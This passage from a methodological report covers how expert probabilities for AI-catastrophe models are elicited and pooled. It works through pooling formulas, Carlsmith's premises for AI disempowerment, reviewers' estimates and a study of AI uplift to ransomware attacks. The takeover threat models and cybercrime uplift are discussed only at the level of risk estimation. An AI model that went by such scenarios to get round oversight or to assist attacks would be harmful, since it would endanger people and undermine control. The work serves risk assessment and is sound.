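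Murray and colleagues use an OR rule of this kind when an attacker can try several routes to the same goal, and a different rule when the attacker can try only one. If two independent routes each have a 50% chance of success, an attacker who can try both succeeds 75% of the time, and one who has to choose succeeds 50% of the time. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, but acknowledge that they have not listed every route. Setting it to zero therefore biases the result downward, as with Carlsmith's chain.

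Software can also introduce assumptions that nobody notices. If participants leave part of a table blank, BARD spreads the missing probability evenly over the remaining possibilities, so an empty yes-or-no row gets 50% for each answer. Carlsmith's argument would leave 57 such rows empty.

### The IDEA protocol and the four-step question

A single probability from an expert doesn't show whether it rests on good evidence or is little more than a guess. People also tend to be overconfident, and Jackson and colleagues list as one of the main limits of Bayesian networks that well-calibrated probabilities are hard to get from experts. Experts are well calibrated if events they give a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time.

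*Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) names four prominent protocols for questioning a group: Delphi, IDEA, the Sheffield protocol and Cooke's protocol. In the Sheffield protocol, the experts discuss the question until they settle on a shared judgment. Cooke's protocol, also called the classical method, weights the experts by their performance on test questions. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) objects that good test questions are hard to find, that they add to everyone's work, and that the scoring often gives all the weight to a single expert. For AI catastrophe, organisers would also need test questions with known answers that indicate how well a person judges unprecedented events.

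IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) classes it as a hybrid, because the experts talk to each other but a formula combines their answers. In the version Murray and colleagues use, each expert first studies the material alone and gives estimates with written reasons. The organisers then calculate the median answers, identify the largest disagreements and lead a discussion of them. Afterwards each expert receives a summary and gives a second estimate in private, with no obligation to agree with the group or change their first answer. The organisers combine only the second set of answers.

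For each number, the experts answer four questions in this order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

People who start from a best guess tend to set the limits too close to it, so experts following the protocol give the limits first. They choose their own range and, in the last question, say how much they trust it. The procedure also adds work. The node with four parents needed 80 probabilities from five experts, but four questions for each row over two rounds raise that to 640 answers.

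The modeller then turns the four answers into a curve that shows how plausible the expert finds each value. For probabilities, Murray and his co-workers use Beta distributions, which run from 0 to 1 and can be skewed in either direction. Suppose an expert gives a lowest value of 20%, a highest of 65%, a best guess of 33% and a confidence of 80%. The Beta distribution with parameters 3 and 5 fits these answers well, because it peaks at one third and has about 80% of its area between 20% and 65%.

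The average of that curve is 37.5%, not 33%, because the range extends further above the best guess than below it. The difference grows when a model multiplies the probabilities of several steps. If an argument has five such steps and the expert's uncertainty about each is independent of the others, multiplying the best guesses gives 0.41%, while multiplying the averages gives 0.74%. Murray and colleagues therefore use Monte Carlo simulation, drawing random values from the curves instead of multiplying best guesses. The MTAIR team planned to do the same with its inputs.

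The fourth question makes the most sense for events that happen often. In the cybercrime study, the "true value" is the average success rate over many attempts, and the range shows how uncertain an expert is about that average. An AI takeover would happen at most once, so there is no success rate for the range to contain. Some experts might think the question asks how much new evidence could change their estimate, and others might give an arbitrary margin. Organisers who use the protocol for such events need to tell the experts which meaning they intend.

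### A panel on AI-assisted cybercrime

Murray and colleagues built nine models for scenarios ranging from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a state. Each model calculates expected annual losses by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attempts per year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. They use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods and aims, to divide an attack into steps.

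The team and its advisers, rather than the panel, chose this structure. Murray and colleagues explain the trade-off in deciding how finely to divide an attack. Narrow questions are easier to answer and to match with a test of AI ability. But an expert estimating a broad step can allow for routes nobody has written down, and each subdivision loses some of them. Experts answering narrow questions may also have different attacks in mind, and the combined figure then doesn't describe an attack that any of them imagined.

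An attack in these models succeeds only if every step does, so each step needs a probability only for the case in which the earlier ones have succeeded. Carlsmith avoided most of his probability tables in the same way, with a similar drawback. The network gives the overall probability of a successful attack, but it can't be used to work out much else, such as how the success of one step changes the probability of another.

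The team first estimated each quantity for a world without useful AI, based on incident reports and statistics, and had an outside expert review the figures. To test whether such reviews catch errors, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model, along with the supporting arguments. The reviewer questioned all three. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since there was only one reviewer, who knew that some figures might be false. The test also suggests that existing numbers might bias the people asked to correct them. For one step, the team had changed its own estimate of 50% to 85%, and the reviewer suggested 60%. That may have been the reviewer's independent opinion, or the false figure may have raised it.

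The team next linked the models to AI progress using two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks: Cybench, made up of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, based on flaws in real software. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark for the panel. For each task, they asked the experts what value a model parameter would take if this were the hardest task the attackers' AI could reliably solve. The answers map benchmark results to parameter values, so modelers can enter a new AI system's scores without questioning the experts again.

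A map of this kind requires interpolating between the levels the experts considered. A smooth line may not be appropriate, because the panel described a flat stretch and then a sudden jump for two of the steps. A system that scores between two levels could be on either side of the jump. The map also stops being informative once AI systems can solve all the tasks.

Only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, went to the human panel. Language models playing the part of experts supplied the estimates for the other eight. The nine panellists answered in two rounds, with an online workshop led by skilled forecasters in between. In each round, every expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, which made 50 estimates. Each estimate required four answers, for a total of 3,600 from the whole panel over both rounds. The team had already tried to limit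 the burden by leaving out steps that attackers complete at least 85% of the time without AI.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI, and higher still with a hypothetical system that could solve all the chosen tasks. In the ransomware scenario, the human panel expected a much larger increase than the simulated experts did, more than ten times as large in some comparisons. A minority of very high values raised the average of the panel's distribution above the middle half of its values. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

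In the two scenarios where AI appeared to reduce losses, the simulated experts thought that current AI might hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than those in the no-AI estimates. Cutting off the high end of a range lowers its average, so some of the apparent fall in risk came from how they expressed their uncertainty.

### Where the panel disagreed

The panellists differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew with the difficulty of the task that the AI could solve. Part of the reason may be that a probability can't exceed 100%. If a step already succeeds 60% of the time without AI, and AI doesn't make attackers worse, the highest and lowest estimates of its success rate with AI can differ by a factor of at most 1.7. Estimates of the number of attackers have no similar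 limit, and total losses rise in direct proportion to that number.

The workshop brought out some of the reasons.

| Quantity | Why AI might increase it a lot | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Newcomers could work without joining an established criminal network | Criminals need a reputation and contacts, which AI can't supply |
| Attacks per year | AI could do the slow technical work | Groups may think that more attacks are too risky |
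| Probability that a victim pays | AI could help criminals find valuable data and write persuasively | Company policy and professional negotiators largely decide the matter |
| Cost of recovery | Intruders who get further would do more damage | Small companies have few internal barriers, so intruders already reach most of what they want |

The panel disagreed about the probability of payment more than about most other attack steps, and the disagreement was largely about AI in general. The panel had to judge from an AI system's results on hacking tasks whether it would help with extortion. Some argued that in older models all abilities improved together, so a model that was good at programming was also good at negotiating. Newer training methods can produce a system that is excellent at technical work but hardly better at writing. An expert's view on whether abilities improve together should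 affect every estimate that relies on a benchmark for a different skill, but the network has no node for it, just as Carlsmith's chain has none for instrumental convergence.

A missing arrow causes a related problem. If AI makes attacks more likely to succeed, more criminals will probably attempt them. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't measure this connection. An expert who considers it important can raise the estimate for the number of attackers, but others may not think to do so, and the experts' answers will then rest on different assumptions.

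The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as one might expect if they knew their colleagues disagreed. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38. A low correlation doesn't prove that an expert was overconfident, since the whole group could be wrong. But the variation means that narrow ranges from two experts may reflect very different attitudes to disagreement.

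### What discussion does to disagreement

Some disagreements disappear once people discuss them. One panellist gave a value with AI that was only a third of the value without it, and Murray and colleagues suspect that this person had overlooked the starting figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability, which could be a mistake or a considered view that the benchmark is unrelated to the quantity. A facilitator can ask which it was, since the number alone is not enough to tell.

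Discussion can also make people agree for bad reasons. Nicholson and colleagues note that group members often stick close to the first answer they hear, defer to people of higher rank, and avoid dissent. Delphi's anonymity and private first answers reduce these pressures. In the research they cite, Delphi groups generally did better than groups that talked freely, and better than the average of the members' first answers. But that research mostly concerned short-term forecasts and estimates of quantities, where somebody could later check the answers. Nobody can yet check forecasts of AI catastrophe this way. A live workshop also loses some of Delphi's protection, at least if the participants know who gave which estimate.

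Suppose five experts put the probability of a serious AI incident at 5%, 10%, 10%, 15% and 60%. In the discussion, the fifth expert discovers that the others were not counting minor incidents, and changes 60% to 15%. The disagreement has shrunk because a misunderstanding was cleared up. Suppose instead that the fifth expert understood the question and expects companies to hide early failures until a large one occurs, but moves to 15% because the others seem confident. The second-round numbers are the same in both cases, but in the second case the model leaves out a serious argument and makes the experts look more certain than they have reason to be.

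The written reasons from each round help tell these cases apart. If an expert's number and reason both change, the discussion probably taught that person something. If the number moves toward the group while the reason stays the same, the organisers should ask why. They should also keep every expert's answers from both rounds, because nobody can recover the separate views from the consensus alone.

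## Pooling several experts' probabilities into one

A panel may still disagree after its second round of answers, but a conditional probability table has room for only one number in each row. Pooling means calculating that number from the experts' separate probabilities with a formula. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveyed the many formulas that already existed, and *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) concludes that no single one suits every occasion. The organisers also have to decide whether to pool the experts' probabilities for each step of an argument or only those for the final outcome.

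### The linear and logarithmic pools

The linear pool is a weighted arithmetic average. The pooled probability of an outcome x is

P(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + … + wₙPₙ(x)

where P₁(x) is the first expert's probability and w₁ is that expert's weight. No weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1.

The logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric average, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 1:

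P(x) = P₁(x)^w₁ × P₂(x)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ ÷ Z

Z is the sum of the same product over every possible outcome.

For a yes-or-no event and equal weights, the logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the experts' odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 80% corresponds to odds of 4 and 10% to odds of 1/9. The geometric mean of these two odds is the square root of their product, 2/3, which corresponds to a probability of 40%. The linear pool of 80% and 10% is 45%.

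The two pools differ much more when an expert gives an extreme probability. If one expert puts a catastrophe at 10% and another at one in a million, the linear pool is 5% and the logarithmic pool about 0.03%. If the second expert switches to one in a hundred million, the linear pool stays at 5% but the logarithmic pool falls to 0.003%. Hardly anyone could give evidence for one in a million over one in a hundred million, or the reverse.

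If any expert with a positive weight gives a probability of zero, the logarithmic pool is also zero, which *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the "veto effect". Similarly, a probability of 100% makes the pool 100%. Soares gave two of Carlsmith's premises 100%, probably because he was rounding, so a logarithmic pool of their figures for those premises is 100% regardless of Carlsmith's own figures.

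### One disagreement, four answers

Suppose a catastrophe will happen if and only if two premises are both true. Expert A gives each premise a probability of 80%, expert B gives each 10%, and both consider the premises independent. A therefore puts the catastrophe at 64% and B at 1%. Even if the organisers weight the two experts equally, they can get at least four different results, depending on how they pool the probabilities.

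| Method | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Average the experts' final answers | 32.5% |
| Average their answers for each premise, then multiply | 20% |
| Pool all four combinations of the premises logarithmically | 16% |
| Pool only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" logarithmically | 12% |

The first two methods both use arithmetic averages but make different assumptions about who is right. Averaging the final answers is like tossing one coin to decide whether to believe A or B about everything. Averaging each premise is like tossing a separate coin for each one, so A may be right about the first premise and B about the second. Separate coins make sense if the two disagreements are unrelated. If A and B disagree about both premises because they disagree about, say, the competence of governments, one coin is closer to the truth. The choice matters more in longer arguments. With six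 premises and the same probabilities, averaging the final answers gives 13%, while averaging each premise gives 0.8%.

To see where the other two results come from, the organisers have to pool the whole joint distribution.

| First premise | Second premise | A | B | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 64% | 1% | 32.5% | 16% |
| true | false | 16% | 9% | 12.5% | 24% |
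| false | true | 16% | 9% | 12.5% | 24% |
| false | false | 4% | 81% | 42.5% | 36% |

In the logarithmic pool, each premise has a probability of 40% and the probability that both are true is 16%, which is 40% of 40%, so the premises are still independent. The linear pool makes them dependent. Each has a probability of 45%, but if the first turns out to be true, the probability of the second rises to 72% (the 32.5% probability that both are true, divided by 45%). Neither expert believes in this link, which appears because the truth of the first premise is evidence that A is the better judge, and A also expects the second to be true.

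The linear pool therefore loses an independence that both experts accept. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, doubt that this is always a fault. They think a pool should preserve an independence that reflects how causes are connected, but see little reason to preserve an accidental one. For someone who doesn't know whether to trust A or B, the dependence that the pool introduces is correct, and an estimate that ignores it is too low.

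The gap between 16% and 12% has another cause, which is whether the safe combinations are pooled separately or merged first. Before rescaling, the logarithmic pool gives the catastrophe a score of 0.08, the square root of 0.64 × 0.01. The three safe combinations score 0.12, 0.12 and 0.18, or 0.42 in total, so the catastrophe's share is 16%. If the organisers merge the safe combinations into a single outcome before pooling, A gives it 36% and B 99%. It then scores 0.60, and the catastrophe's share falls to 12%. Keeping the combinations separate lowers their total score because A and B disagree about how humanity would stay safe. A thinks one premise would probably still be true, and B thinks probably neither would.

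Dividing the catastrophe into types has the opposite effect. Suppose two experts both put the total risk at 20%, but one attributes nine-tenths of it to a sudden AI takeover and the other attributes nine-tenths to a gradual loss of control. A logarithmic pool over the three outcomes (takeover, gradual loss of control and safety) lowers the total risk to 13%.

The order of the four results also depends on the experts' probabilities. With Carlsmith's and Soares's figures, averaging the final probabilities gives 37%, averaging the probabilities for each premise and multiplying those averages gives 23%, and taking the geometric mean of the final odds gives 26%.

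### New evidence and the order of pooling

The linear pool gives the same probability for an event however finely the organisers divide the outcomes. Dietrich and List point out that this protects it against manipulation, because nobody can change the pooled probability of snow by adding hail to the list of questions. They cite a theorem that, with three or more possible outcomes, linear pools are the only pooling methods that preserve unanimous opinions and make each event's pooled probability depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event.

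The logarithmic pool has a different advantage, called external Bayesianity. When new evidence arrives, updating each expert's probabilities and then pooling them gives the same result as pooling first and updating once, provided all the experts agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis. *LLM-Prior* (2025) recommends the logarithmic pool partly for this reason.

If a new experiment gives a result that is four times as likely when the first premise in the example is true as when it is false, A's odds rise from 4 to 16 (a probability of 94%) and B's rise from 1/9 to 4/9 (31%).

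| | Pool first, then update | Update each expert, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 77% | 62% |
| Logarithmic pool | 73% | 73% |

The logarithmic pool works because every expert's odds are multiplied by the same factor of four. Raising four to the power of each expert's weight and multiplying the results gives four again if the weights add up to 1. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) traces the requirement to the statistician Albert Madansky.

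The linear pool fails because the organisers did not update the weights. A thought the result more likely than B did, so the result should also raise A's weight. Suppose the result had an 80% chance if the premise were true and a 20% chance otherwise. A gave it an overall probability of 68% and B gave it 26%, so A's weight should rise from 50% to 72%. Averaging their updated probabilities of 94% and 31% with the new weights gives 77%, the same as pooling first and then updating. Maintainers who use a linear pool should therefore store each expert's figures separately and revise the weights as well as the probabilities. A worldview variable, which is a node added to the model to represent which expert is right, makes both revisions automatically.

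Neither pool accounts for experts who know different things. Suppose two experts start at 50%, and each finds separate, independent evidence that raises their probability to 80%. Together they should be more confident than either is alone. Multiplying their odds of 4 to 1 gives 16 to 1, or about 94%, but both pools give 80%. Dietrich and List recommend multiplying when the experts' information is private, and geometric averaging when they share it. Most panels are somewhere in between, though one that has spent a workshop exchanging reasons is closer to the second case. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* develops a formula that allows for overlapping information, and finds that the result is quite sensitive to the overlap.

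When experts each supply a curve for an uncertain number, as Murray and colleagues' panel did, organisers must also choose between a pooled curve that keeps separate peaks and one that merges them. If one expert's curve has a narrow peak near 10% and another's has one near 80%, their linear pool has two peaks, while their logarithmic pool has a single peak in between, at a value both experts consider implausible. A curve with one peak is easier to calculate with, but readers would think the panel roughly agreed.

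### Why no pool has every desirable property

*Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 1999) collects the main impossibility theorems and extends them to Bayesian networks. The theorems all exclude dictatorship, which simply copies one expert's probabilities, because it satisfies the other requirements trivially.

Christian Genest proved in 1984 that no other rule can do all of the following:

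- reproduce the experts' opinions when they are unanimous;
- give the same answer whether the organisers merge outcomes before or after pooling;
- give the same answer whether they update before or after pooling.

The linear pool fails the last of these and the logarithmic pool fails the second. In 1987 Genest and Carl Wagner proved a further result about rules, including both of these pools, under which the relative probability of two outcomes depends only on what the experts think of those two. If there are at least five possible outcomes, no such rule except dictatorship preserves every independence on which the experts agree. The logarithmic pool kept A's and B's premises independent only because two yes-or-no premises have just four possible outcomes.

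Many of these independencies concern odd combinations of events that no modeller would care about. Pennock and Wellman therefore require only that the pool preserve any independence the experts agree on between two of the model's own variables. Any rule of the same kind that does this and respects unanimity must still have a dictator.

The earlier example of the company releasing an AI system shows how this can happen. In that example, misalignment and weak monitoring were independent, and both affected the probability of a serious incident. Suppose two experts agree on the graph and on every number except the probability of an incident when the system is misaligned and monitoring is weak, which one puts at 50% and the other at 95%. Both give the system a 20% chance of being misaligned, however good the monitoring is. A logarithmic pool of their joint distributions keeps that 20% if monitoring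 is strong but lowers it to 17.5% if monitoring is weak, because pooling reduces the probability of the combination whose consequences the experts dispute. The pooled network therefore needs an arrow between misalignment and monitoring, even though both experts consider them independent.

Pennock and Wellman describe how to build such a network. The modeller links all the parents of each node to one another, keeps every link found in any expert's graph, and then adds any links needed to turn the result back into a Bayesian network. *Graphical Models for Groups* gives an algorithm for the same task. The pooled network can become much larger than the originals, since a node with ten parents will have all ten linked to one another.

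A network representing a linear pool usually needs links between nearly all the variables, so it is of little use. Pennock and Wellman suggest keeping the experts' networks separate and averaging their answers to each question. To get a conditional probability, the modeller averages the experts' probabilities that both events occur, averages their probabilities for the condition, and divides the first average by the second. In the example with A and B, the average probability is 32.5% for both premises and 45% for the first, so the probability of the second given the first is 72%. Averaging the experts' conditional probabilities directly would give 45%.

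### Averaging table by table

The organisers got 20% for A and B by averaging each conditional probability table separately, a method that is appealing because it keeps the agreed graph. In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, a paper on a similar approach, Dietrich and List (2014) propose pooling opinions on the basic events first and letting the results constrain the probabilities of events derived from them.

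The drawback is that the result can depend on how the modeller drew the arrows. Pennock and Wellman give an example with two events. One expert puts the first event at 20%, and the second at 40% if the first happens and 60% if it doesn't. The other expert's figures are 80%, 80% and 30%. Averaging each entry gives the second event a probability of 52.5%. If the modeller instead draws the arrow from the second event to the first and recalculates each expert's tables, neither expert's beliefs change, but averaging the new tables gives the second event a probability of 63%.

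A more sophisticated averaging rule doesn't help, because Pennock and Wellman prove that no rule other than dictatorship, which always adopts one expert's probabilities, can combine the experts' probabilities table by table, respect unanimity and depend only on what the experts believe. A modeller can still defend averaging table by table if the arrows follow cause and effect and the experts' disagreements about different tables are unrelated. The modeller should state both conditions as assumptions, the first about the world and the second about the experts.

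### Weighting experts by their record

Weights can matter more than the choice of formula. In the example, the linear pool of the final answers rises from 32.5% to 58% if A has 90% of the weight, and falls to 7% if B does.

In Roger Cooke's classical model, the test questions that set the weights come from the experts' own field, and only the organisers know the answers. For every quantity, each expert gives a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. Over many questions, about 90% of the true answers should lie between a well-calibrated expert's low and high values, split evenly around the median. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because very wide ones can easily contain the true answers.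 Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration score falls below a chosen threshold get no weight.

The calibration score drops steeply as more true answers fall outside an expert's ranges. Suppose one expert answers twenty questions and four true answers fall outside the ranges, two too low and two too high. If the rest are split evenly above and below the expert's middle values, the score is 0.62. Another expert who misses ten answers, with the same symmetry, scores about 0.00014, more than 4,000 times less. Scores for narrowness vary far less, so the first expert gets nearly all the weight. This is why critics complain that the method often relies on one person.

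For AI catastrophe, organisers could test A and B on forecasts of next year's benchmark scores or the number of reported cyberattacks, and both might do well. But they disagree mainly about what will happen once AI systems can overpower people, and no past case can show which of them judges that better. Such tests can identify someone who is careless with probabilities, but they give little reason to prefer one careful forecaster's worldview to another's.

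Organisers might also want to give an economist more weight on commercial incentives and an engineer more weight on alignment. Dietrich and List warn that a linear pool whose weights vary from event to event can produce incoherent probabilities. Suppose one expert puts an AI takeover at 60% and a gradual loss of control at 10%, while another gives the opposite figures. Trusting each expert only on the outcome they consider more likely gives the two outcomes a combined probability of 120%, although only one can happen. A modeller can avoid this by varying the weights between tables in a Bayesian network, because any set of complete tables yields a coherent joint distribution. But this means averaging table by table, which has the drawbacks described above.

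Experts who know the pooling formula may also exaggerate. In the example, B can lower the linear pool of the final answers only from 32.5% to 32%, by reporting zero, but can push the logarithmic pool as low as B likes. *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (2026) derives an impossibility theorem about manipulating externally Bayesian pools from a result about automated trading.

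### "Dissolving AI Risk"

The choice of average determined the main figure in a well-known estimate of AI risk. Alex Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), put the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% if someone invents artificial general intelligence. The essay later won a $25,000 third prize from Open Philanthropy, though Schukraft notes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

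Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts to some degree. They gave probabilities for six steps adapted from Carlsmith's premises, without the 2070 deadline. Bates pooled the answers for each step with the geometric mean of odds, and the product of the six results was 18.7%. Respondents also estimated the overall risk directly, and the pooled estimate was 23.2%.

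To get from there to 1.6%, Bates used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to why humanity has seen no aliens. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. If one answer is 10%, the product can't exceed 10%, however high the others are. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds of these 5,000 products. The arithmetic mean of the products is about 9.7%.

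Readers objected that the probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean, as it was in the Analytica model. Bates describes the products as worlds we might be living in, some safer than others. The 5% of worlds where the risk is at least 50% alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points, so the total can't be 1.6%.

Bates replied that either average could be defended, but weakly preferred the geometric mean of odds. An arithmetic mean treats 99% and 99.99% as almost the same opinion, although someone who says 99.99% is claiming far more certainty. Bates also said the essay's main point was the spread of the results, which no average can convey. Funders would do better to find out whether the world is safe or dangerous than to prepare for a medium risk that may not exist.

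The reply is reasonable if the aim is to summarise what a group of forecasters thinks. But the claim that we probably live in a low-risk world treats the products as possible worlds, and on that reading the probability of catastrophe has to be their arithmetic mean. Bates accepted that whether the essay should change a funder's betting odds depends largely on which average is right.

The random mixing also affects the result because it draws the answer for each premise independently, which splits up the answers of people who are pessimistic or optimistic throughout. Bates acknowledges that the method fails if the steps are strongly correlated. When asked about this, Bates recalculated the figures with each respondent's six answers kept together.

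| | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed across respondents | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Missing answers explain a little of the difference between the rows. The choice of average changes the result by a factor of six or more, and keeping the answers together nearly doubles the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean also depends heavily on a few extreme answers. It rose from 1.6% to about 7% when Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question.

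## Keeping several worldviews apart in one model

Pooling combines the experts' beliefs into one number for each row of a table, so the model no longer records who believed what. Modellers can instead store each expert's beliefs separately and combine them only when someone needs an overall figure. In the simplest design, all the experts share the same graph, but each has their own numbers. More flexible designs also let experts disagree about the graph's arrows or the kind of model to use.

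### One structure with a set of numbers for each expert

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises and published twelve of the reviews. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, about the same premises. The table's figures are percentages. The last column gives each reviewer's overall probability of catastrophe by 2070, which need not equal the product of the other six figures.

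| | 1. APS systems feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment harder | 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
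| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |

The table omits two reviewers whose answers don't fit it. An anonymous computer scientist gave no figure for premise 3 and put the overall risk below 0.001%. Soares merged the six premises into three, gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, and put the overall risk above 77%. His quick estimates for the original six premises imply 69%. The twelve reviewers' overall figures have a median of about 3% and a mean of about 17%.

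Wallace and the anonymous engineer both put the chance of disempowerment at about 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubts that anyone will be able to build APS systems by 2070, while the engineer expects them but thinks people will correct problems before they do great damage. If a company showed tomorrow that such systems were feasible, Wallace's figures would imply a 17% chance of disempowerment, while the engineer's estimate would rise only from 2.3% to 2.5%. Pooling the two estimates into a single 2% would hide that Wallace's is far more sensitive to such news.

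The superforecasters give higher probabilities than Carlsmith for each of the first three premises, and their medians imply a 42% chance that all three are true, against his 21%. But they give only a 0.5% chance that the last three premises are all true if the first three hold, against his 25%. If Carlsmith adopted their figures for the first three premises alone, his total would double to 10%, moving further from theirs. He regards premise 6 as largely a question of ethics, on which he sees less reason to defer to forecasters. A user who shares that view can combine the superforecasters' first five figures with Carlsmith's sixth, for a total of 0.5%.

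The overall estimates are also worth storing, because they can differ from the product of the answers on individual premises. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate is 65%. In his review, he raises Soares's worry that long chains of premises push estimates down. Lifland's answers multiply to his overall estimate of 30%, but he puts the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%, partly because the premises leave out some scenarios. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their median overall estimate. The two can differ because a different forecaster may be in the middle on each question.

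In May 2026, a team from AI Safety Camp published an online model that lets anyone enter a set of numbers. Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, wanted a structure that people of every worldview could accept. They therefore used a tree that divides possible worlds into two kinds at each branching point, relying only on a rule of probability:

P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(catastrophe | A) + P(not A) × P(catastrophe | not A)

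The first branching point is whether AI makes catastrophe more likely. If it does, the next is whether most of the danger comes from one AI system or several. If the danger comes from one system, the last two are whether that system has an internal model of the catastrophe and whether it expects the catastrophe to happen. Users enter their probabilities, and the site calculates how much changing each one would change the total.

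The site can also compare two users' worldviews by replacing one user's answer to a single question with the other's. In an example from Herrington and colleagues, one user thinks that danger from several AI systems would lead to catastrophe 10% of the time, and another says 15%. Adopting the second user's answer would raise the first user's total by 2.2 percentage points, while adopting the first user's answer would lower the second's by 2.4. The effects differ because the first user gives that branch a probability of 44% and the second gives it 48%. The site offers ready-made worldviews for well-known people, but an AI system estimated these from public statements, and those people have not endorsed them.

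People object to the choice of A rather than to the rule of probability, which is true whatever A is. Commenters wrote that the questions about the AI's internal model were irrelevant to their forecasts, and that the tree lacked the questions they cared about most: whether AI abilities will grow suddenly, whether current alignment methods will keep working, and whether governments will agree to a ban. One defender of the map accepted that parts of any shared structure will be meaningless to some users and essential to others.

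A user whose forecast depends on a ban can still enter correct numbers in a tree that has no node for one. If the user sees a 30% chance of a ban, a 2% risk with it and a 20% risk without it, the total risk is 14.6%, which the user can spread over the tree's branches. But if governments then sign the ban, the user has to work out every number again, because there is no node for the ban to update. Even people on the same project found different trees natural. A participant recalls in *are we locked into p doom* that several members built their own trees, and that the tree they worked on together divided the problem into the AI's capacity and its external environment.

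### A distribution over the experts' numbers

The 2023 Analytica model can replace the separate sets of numbers with a distribution for each premise. It treats the reviewers' answers as a sample from a larger population of experts and fits a logit-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the odds follows a bell curve. Random draws from the six distributions then give a distribution for the probability of catastrophe. Its spread represents variation among experts, while each point in it is a probability that represents uncertainty about the outcome.

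In the pooling example, experts A and B put the catastrophe at 64% and 1%. The extra layer records both estimates, with half the weight on each. Their mean is 32.5%, so someone who trusts the experts equally and has to act today should use the same probability as if both had said 32.5%. But because they disagree, learning which of them is right would move that probability to 64% or 1%.

The Analytica model draws its answers for each premise independently, so it doesn't preserve those two opinions. It would give a quarter of the weight to 64%, a quarter to 1% and half to 8%. Neither expert believes the 8% figure, which multiplies A's 80% for one premise by B's 10% for the other. The same mixing of answers lowered the estimates in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*.

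The reviewers' actual answers suggest this matters. Under the fitted distribution, about one expert in ten would put the probability of catastrophe above roughly 15%, but three of the twelve reviewers did (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Soares). Independent draws rarely produce someone who is pessimistic about every step, and people who reject the premises, as Soares did, don't supply all the figures needed for the curves.

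Modellers can avoid mixing different experts' views by sampling one expert's full set of estimates at a time, or by fitting curves that are correlated across the premises. But fitted curves don't record which expert gave which estimates. Modellers need that record because, if the first premise turns out to be true, the experts who expected it deserve more weight on the second.

### A worldview variable

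A worldview variable provides that record. The modeller adds a node, W, whose value says which expert or school is right, and draws an arrow from it to every node on which they disagree. Each table then has a separate block of rows for each worldview. The overall probability of catastrophe is the average across worldviews, weighted by how likely each one is to be right:

P(catastrophe) = P(W = A) × P(catastrophe | W = A) + P(W = B) × P(catastrophe | W = B)

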